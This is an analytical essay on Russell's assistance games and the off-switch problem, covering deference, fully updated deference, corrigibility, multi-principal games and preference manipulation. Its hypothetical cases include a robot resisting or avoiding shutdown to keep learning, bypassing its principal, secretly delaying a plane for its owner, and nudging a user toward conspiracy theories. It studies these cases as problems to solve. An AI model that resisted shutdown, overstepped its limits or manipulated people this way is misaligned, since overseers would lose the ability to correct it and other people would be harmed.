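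Neth also questions whether Robbie would want to learn at all. The usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that he maximises expected utility and is certain that he will update by Bayes' rule. Designers may prefer a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such a robot sometimes avoids information because it might be misleading. In the extreme case, Robbie judges every option by its worst outcome. If Harriet might approve a terrible hotel by mistake, he switches himself off instead of asking her. This would be harmless in the hotel case, but he would not be deferring to Harriet. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is also too slow for any large problem, so a realistic robot would have some doubt about its own reasoning. That doubt matters only if Robbie himself has to act on Harriet's answer, because he cannot mishandle a switch that works automatically.

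If Robbie's prior is reasonable, Harriet loses very little when he doesn't ask. In the 1.2 per cent case, the most he gives up by his own estimate is half a unit. But his estimate may be badly wrong. Neth points out that Russell turned to uncertainty because nobody can write down the right objective, and that writing down the right prior may be just as hard. A robot with a strange prior could be confident that Harriet would love an orange sky and dismiss her objection as noise.

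### When Robbie knows something Harriet doesn't

So far, Harriet has known everything relevant about the hotel. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption. In its main example, recast here with Harriet and Robbie, Harriet wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only Robbie knows whether the code he has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

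| Harriet's version | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If Robbie always waits, Harriet switches him off on version 1.0, because running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so she lets him go ahead. The average over both versions is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

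They do better if Robbie runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When Robbie waits, Harriet can infer that the code is modern, so she stops him on version 1.0 and lets him run it on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, which is higher than with any other strategy. Although Harriet is perfectly rational and Robbie wants only what she wants, he bypasses her half the time, and in a quarter of all cases he runs code she would have stopped if she had known it was legacy.

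If Robbie could tell Harriet which code he had, he could always defer and they would average 2. But a smaller improvement in what Harriet knows can make him defer less. In a variant with three versions, Robbie always waits when Harriet sees only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. When she can see the full number, their average rises from 1 to 1.33, but under the best strategy he runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that letting Robbie send a few more messages can also make him defer less.

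Such gaps in knowledge are probably common. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that has inspected its workspace and a software agent that has read a codebase, both of which may know of dangers that their supervisors cannot see.

### What happens when Robbie has finished learning

Robbie's reason for asking gets weaker as he learns. On page 200 Russell considers whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring, and answers "yes and yes." If Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, he will become certain of them and do what she would have done, so she will never want to switch him off. If his prior rules them out, he may become certain of the wrong preferences, as in the example where paperclips were worth 12 cents to her, and he will no longer let her stop him. Russell notes that this could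 be serious if Harriet were very ill and Robbie had to weigh the length of her life against its quality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off even while it is uncertain which goal is right. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out their argument. A machine believes that one of three goals is right and begins to pursue the most likely one. When it sees its programmers heading for the off switch, it infers that it chose wrongly, which leaves two equally likely goals. Suppose, with invented scores, that a compromise between these goals would score 50, while people acting without the machine, who know the right goal but are less capable, would score 70. Shutting down is then better than compromising, as Russell would expect. But the machine could also prevent the shutdown, study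 people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a score of 100. It can foresee this from the start, so it already has a reason to resist.

In the hotel game, Robbie can learn only from Harriet's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose Robbie could block the switch and read Harriet's messages to find out exactly what the hotel is worth to her. That would be worth 18 to him, as much as waiting for a Harriet who never errs and more than waiting for one who sometimes does. Making him believe that he can't learn from her behaviour would not help, because then he would learn nothing from her use of the switch either.

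Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if the robot is wrong about human preferences. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or +54. Since both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In half of these cases the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95 per cent of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the human's average result is negative whatever she does.

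Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the order to shut down as information and still concludes that it should continue. If the programmers hard-code it to obey the switch, the human can average +0.9. But the robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can, much as Russell's loophole principle predicts. Carey argues that a shutdown button should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check, rather than on an entire prior being right.

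Scott Alexander explained the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he also relayed replies from Russell and Yudkowsky. In his example, a machine is mistakenly certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that they know the right colour. The machine asks them their favourite colour, kills them and makes red paperclips.

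Russell replied that a machine could reach this state only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except paperclips. He also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so if it might harm people, the machine has a reason to ask first. He added that if the machine's final estimate of human preferences were close enough to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain or right. He thinks any rule people can now write for learning human preferences would lead the machine to an estimate far from the real ones.

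Alexander declined to judge between them, but he thought the crux was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that it can never correct. This seems right, and here the evidence favours Yudkowsky's worry more than Russell's reassurance. Russell's 99.9 per cent measures how good the outcome is, not how complete the model is. A model that omits one concern out of a thousand may still lead to a terrible outcome, because an optimiser can push whatever is missing to an extreme. The objection shows that Robbie's uncertainty gives little protection against a bad prior, though not that he would be dangerous with a good one.

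### A robot that obeys or a robot that is right

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah does not consider it a flaw that a well-designed assistant might refuse to let people switch it off, just as parents who care about an angry toddler will not kill themselves because the toddler wishes they were dead. He also does not object to a robot that ends up pursuing a fixed goal, as long as the goal is the right one. If a machine had a billion years ahead of it, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about what people want, if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the fact would double the value of everything the machine did afterwards.

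Shah's reply assumes that the machine interprets the evidence correctly, and he acknowledges that the margin for error may be narrow. But he doubts that a small mistake would leave a machine willing to murder people, since there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered. The toddler comparison works because people can check that the parents know better, whereas an off switch for Robbie is most useful when nobody can check whether he knows better.

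The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats shutdown as a separate problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that tries neither to prevent nor to cause the use of its off switch, and that otherwise pursues its goals effectively. Robbie meets these conditions only sometimes. With the hotel prior, he bypasses Harriet if she errs more than 31 per cent of the time. If the prior runs from −60 to 40, the same error rate makes him switch himself off.

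In the off-switch game, the robot tries to do what is best for Harriet, so it obeys her only when her decisions are the best guide to what that is. Thornley wants the switch to work even if the robot is wrong about what is best, which is difficult to achieve with an agent that has ordinary preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his theorem that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one. Robbie meets this condition if he has finished learning and is sure of his plan, even if the plan is bad.

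*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's own proposal as an agent with incomplete preferences, which is neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time. The proposal does not rely on uncertainty about human preferences. The agent would have no reason to fight for its survival even if it had badly misunderstood Harriet. Its own survival would also give it no reason to stop a two-year-old from pressing the button on the motorway, so its designers would have to keep the button out of the child's reach.

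## Whom Robbie should serve: the anniversary dinner and the Somalia problem

Even if Harriet's off switch protects her from Robbie, the two of them could still harm other people. Russell begins chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* by remarking that a world with one perfectly rational Harriet and one helpful Robbie would be in good shape, and then considers a world with many people. Differences in taste don't trouble him, since a robot can learn to avoid meat in a vegetarian household and still cook it for neighbours who borrow the robot. He is more concerned that helping one person can harm another.

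### The anniversary dinner

On page 215, Robbie reminds Harriet that she and her husband are having dinner at seven for their twentieth anniversary, but she has a meeting with the secretary-general at half past seven. Robbie had warned her about the clash, but she overrode him. He tells her not to worry, because he has arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. The secretary-general apologises and offers lunch the next day.

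If Harriet cared about the other people affected, a loyal Robbie would never delay a plane for her, because she would not want it. Russell worries about a Harriet who is indifferent to others. For her, Robbie would delay planes and perhaps steal from online bank accounts.

One proposed remedy is strict liability, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer liable for whatever Robbie does, as a dog's owner is for a bite. Russell replies that this gives Robbie a reason to keep Harriet out of trouble but no reason not to delay the planes, so he would delay them in ways that nobody could detect.

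This is an instance of what Russell calls the loophole principle (pages 202 and 203). The logician Moshe Vardi had suggested telling the coffee robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell answers that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it. He points to tax law, which legislators have tried and failed to rid of loopholes for thousands of years. Tax law is only an analogy, and liability may work well enough on robots too weak to hide what they do, but liability gets less reliable as Robbie gets more capable.

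Even a law-abiding Robbie would be unpleasant to live near if Harriet were indifferent to other people. He would jump queues at the supermarket. If a passer-by had a heart attack, he would walk on so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes he found. People leave most loopholes alone because they understand the moral principle behind a law or aren't clever enough to get round it, but neither would restrain Robbie. A sadistic Harriet would be worse still, because Robbie would look for ways to hurt people and then tell her about it so that she could enjoy it.

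### Counting everyone

Russell proposes instead that Robbie count other people's preferences as well as Harriet's. He starts from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. Harsanyi also proved a theorem about anyone who acts for a group. If the agent and all the members maximise expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member is, then the agent must be maximising a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

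The theorem leaves the weights open, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since someone equally likely to be any member of the group would count them all alike. The theorem also assumes that the members share the same beliefs about the world. Russell and two colleagues found that without this assumption, the weights must shift over time towards those whose predictions come true. In Russell's example, Alice is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both are happy if Robbie promises the film if it rains and the beach if it is sunny, because each expects to get the outing they want.

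Harsanyi left malicious preferences out of the sum, and Russell cautiously agrees. A simple model from the book shows why. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a caring factor times Bob's well-being, and Bob's utility has the same form. If Robbie adds the two utilities, Bob's well-being gets a weight of 1 plus Alice's caring factor. That weight is 1 if she is indifferent to him and 0.5 if her factor is −0.5. If her factor is below −1, the weight is negative and Robbie will work to make Bob worse off. If Robbie ignores her malice, he treats her negative factor as zero, and Bob's well-being gets a weight of 1.

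Envy is harder to remove. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 but also loses 0.25 for each unit by which Bob is better off than she is. Her utility is then 1.25 times her own well-being plus 0.25 times Bob's. Dividing by 1.25 gives a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy, so she makes exactly the same choices as someone who cares less and envies nobody. To ignore envy, Robbie would have to treat these two people differently, but he could not tell them apart by their choices. Russell acknowledges the difficulty and adds that pride and envy may be too bound up with self-esteem to discard.

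### The Somalia problem

Russell then supposes that Harriet has solved all this and that robots everywhere run on impartial principles (page 226). She comes home hungry after a day without lunch and asks Robbie for dinner. He tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, so he is leaving now and she should make her own dinner. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and humanity would not benefit from its impartiality.

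Russell suggests several remedies but doesn't work them out. Robbie could have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to the price she paid. Society could compensate her when it uses his services. Robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once.

To see how these remedies interact, suppose Robbie multiplies Harriet's utility by a loyalty weight *w* and gives everyone else's a weight of 1. He is impartial if *w* is 1 and approaches pure loyalty as *w* grows. He puts Harriet first when *w* times her gain exceeds the total loss to others.

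| What Robbie could do for Harriet | Her gain | Loss to others | He does it if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner instead of going to Somalia | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Delay the secretary-general's plane | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Ignore the heart attack to save the ice cream | 0.1 | 500 | 5,000 |

No single value of the weight *w* gives the result most people would want in both the anniversary dinner and the Somalia problem. Harriet gets her dinner only if *w* is above 50, but Robbie is then loyal enough to delay planes too. If *w* is below 8, the planes leave on time, but Harriet has to cook for herself.

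Coordination among robots helps because, if enough others have already gone, Robbie's help in Somalia may be worth only 10, and he stays home once *w* is above 5. With a weight of 6, he then cooks the dinner and doesn't delay the plane. Compensating Harriet doesn't change Robbie's decision, but it gives her a reason to buy him. If she receives something worth 3 to her whenever he leaves, she gains more from his absence than from his cooking. Tying loyalty to the purchase price looks less promising, since anyone rich enough to buy a weight above 8 could have planes delayed.

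### A good assistant

The weight works poorly in these cases partly because, under it, sabotaging a plane and staying home rather than going to Somalia are the same kind of act and differ only in their total benefits and harms. Most people would say that Robbie may cook for his owner but may not tamper with aircraft.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues base their proposal on distinctions of this sort. They argue that the people an AI system affects should negotiate norms suited to its social role, and that the system should follow those norms instead of maximising anyone's preferences. A good assistant promotes one person's interests within limits. It may try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone, and may refuse to help. On this account, Robbie cooks the dinner and leaves the plane alone, and he doesn't need to work out how much Harriet's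 interests count relative to those of people in Somalia.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that an impartially benevolent AI is politically infeasible, because building one would conflict with the incentives of every developer able to do it. This is the Somalia problem with the developer in Harriet's place. Russell reaches much the same conclusion about the market for impartial robots, but he hopes to repair the scheme, while they would abandon it.

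Russell has some answers to the paper. It cites his book among works that aim at self-regarding preferences, but the book spends several pages on how much people care about each other. He also accepts moral rules as a means to good consequences. A machine with limited computing power may do more good by following them than by calculating every consequence each time, just as a chess program plays better with a set of standard openings (page 218). And he could apply the loophole principle to any norm that merely restrains a machine which otherwise maximises Harriet's utility.

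The last objection does not quite apply to the proposal, because Robbie's aim would be to follow the norms, not to pursue some other aim within them. But somebody still has to train Robbie to have that aim and check that he has it, which is no easier than checking that he wants to help Harriet. Role norms handle the plane and the dinner better than a loyalty weight does. They give less guidance when the parties can't agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but someone would still have to work out what those are.

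### Why people might mislead Robbie

A Robbie who adds up utilities has to compare how much things matter to different people. Alice may value a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000. Either way she will accept one pinprick for one lollipop, so her choices between them don't reveal the scale. The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that such comparisons were impossible or meaningless, but Russell doubts that people's scales differ by very large factors. He suggests comparing lollipops and pinpricks with something everyone has in roughly equal amounts, such as time, using an extra five-minute wait at an airport as an example.

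Robbie could avoid the comparison by using only the order in which people rank their options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, illustrates the problem he would then face. In its example, 23 voters rank options A, B and C as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
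| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to the voters' next choices, A wins. In pairwise comparisons, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, forming a cycle. A third standard method breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. His theorem doesn't apply to adding utilities, but that works only if Robbie can compare how strong different people's preferences are.

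If the strength of people's preferences counts, they have a reason to exaggerate it. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an AI's answer out of 10. Two give it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, so honest ratings would average 5. By reporting 0, the third person pulls the average down to 4, closer to the score she wants. This wouldn't work if the system used the median, which would stay at 6. But the median ignores how strongly the people at either end feel, and a utilitarian Robbie needs to take that into account.

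People still have an incentive to mislead a robot that learns by watching what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, including Russell, 2020) extends the assistance game to several humans and one robot that maximises the sum of the humans' payoffs. A single human shares the robot's goal and gains nothing by deceiving it, but when there are several, each can gain by acting as if she likes something more than she does. The paper gives a fast algorithm for finding the most profitable deception against a common type of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

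Their remedy is for Robbie to learn from actions that matter to the people performing them. Suppose Harriet values three restaurants at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and Robbie will book whichever gets the most votes, choosing at random if there is a tie. One of the other two diners votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4, so she lies. Now suppose she votes by eating at a restaurant, and this meal matters to her as much as the one Robbie books. Eating at her favorite is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 in total, and eating at her second choice is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she is honest.

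Fickinger and colleagues calculate that in this voting system, the share of possible preferences that could tempt someone to lie falls from a third to a ninth. If people's own actions matter enough compared with the robot's, no one gains by lying. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks within a day of its release in 2016. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

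This answer works for modest robots, but it gets weaker as Robbie becomes more powerful, because his actions then outweigh anything people do while he watches. In the paperclip game, Harriet makes two items and Robbie makes 90. If he were also serving a neighbour who preferred staples, Harriet could use her two items to mislead him about her preferences and lose little by doing so.

Even if people act honestly, the robot may not be able to tell from their choices which option is best overall. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it for herself. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot reward each person only the first time she picks a given option, which gives her a reason to choose her next favorite afterward. Researchers are still looking for ways to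 give people an incentive to be honest, and the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists several studies from 2025 on truthful reporting and on how much weight to give each party.

### Everest and the durian

Even if Robbie served only Harriet, it would not always be clear what serving her meant. On page 218 she wants to climb Everest. If Robbie cared only about the end result, he might carry her to the summit, and she would be furious, because her preferences include the challenge of getting there herself. Robbie should check her equipment and training and stay available in case of an accident, but he may have to let her run an appreciable risk of death.

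Harriet can also be wrong about what she would like. On page 237 she is convinced that she hates durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. Then someone slips a piece into her fruit salad, and she loves it. Robbie might know her tastes better than she does, for instance from her genes. Russell thinks a tactful robot could help by pointing out such mistakes, but he doesn't say whether Robbie may slip the durian into the salad himself. By the reasoning of the Everest case, that depends on how Harriet feels about being tricked as well as how she feels about the fruit.

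### When Harriet's preferences change

When Harriet discovers durian, she learns what her tastes already were. Russell calls this preference update and separates it from preference change, in which she comes to want something different without learning anything about herself. He finds preference change difficult because it is unclear whether Robbie should serve the earlier Harriet or the later one, and because a robot told to satisfy her preferences has a reason to make them easier to satisfy.

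Russell's examples support different answers about whether to follow a person's earlier or later preferences. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said once he heard the Sirens, and they were right to follow his earlier orders. But people who fall seriously ill often change their minds dramatically about medical treatment, and it is much less obvious that doctors should follow what these patients said when healthy. In a note about machines built in 2019, Russell sides with the people of 2099, because they will have to live with the consequences.

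Forbidding Robbie to change Harriet's preferences won't work, because any useful robot would change her life and therefore what she wants. Russell proposes that Robbie learn which processes of preference change she accepts (page 243). She might welcome changes that come from travel, debate or solitary reflection, even without knowing what they would be, but reject changes caused by a blow to the head. He asks about processes because a wish for a particular change is usually a preference she already has. If she says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

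The proposal has a gap, because Robbie can also shape Harriet's judgement of processes. If he controls what she reads and whom she meets, he could first persuade her that long evenings of his advice are a good way to form opinions, and then give the advice with her approval. If he instead holds her to the judgement she made on the day she bought him, she can never revise it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, formalize this dilemma in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it makes him want more, so each later exposure scores +100. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that always uses his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he starts out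 as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because by then he may ask to stay as he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence people would not want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person that its actions could produce would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

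Role norms do not settle the matter either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to let a person's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating them, but concede that it isn't obvious how to tell acceptable growth from manipulation. Much current work sets the problem aside. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, study games in which the human's preferences may differ from round to round but are all fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods rely on preferences collected at one time, while the people who use the finished model keep changing.

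Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But a friend spends only a few hours a week with Harriet and competes with her other friends for influence, while Robbie lives with her and may choose most of what she sees.
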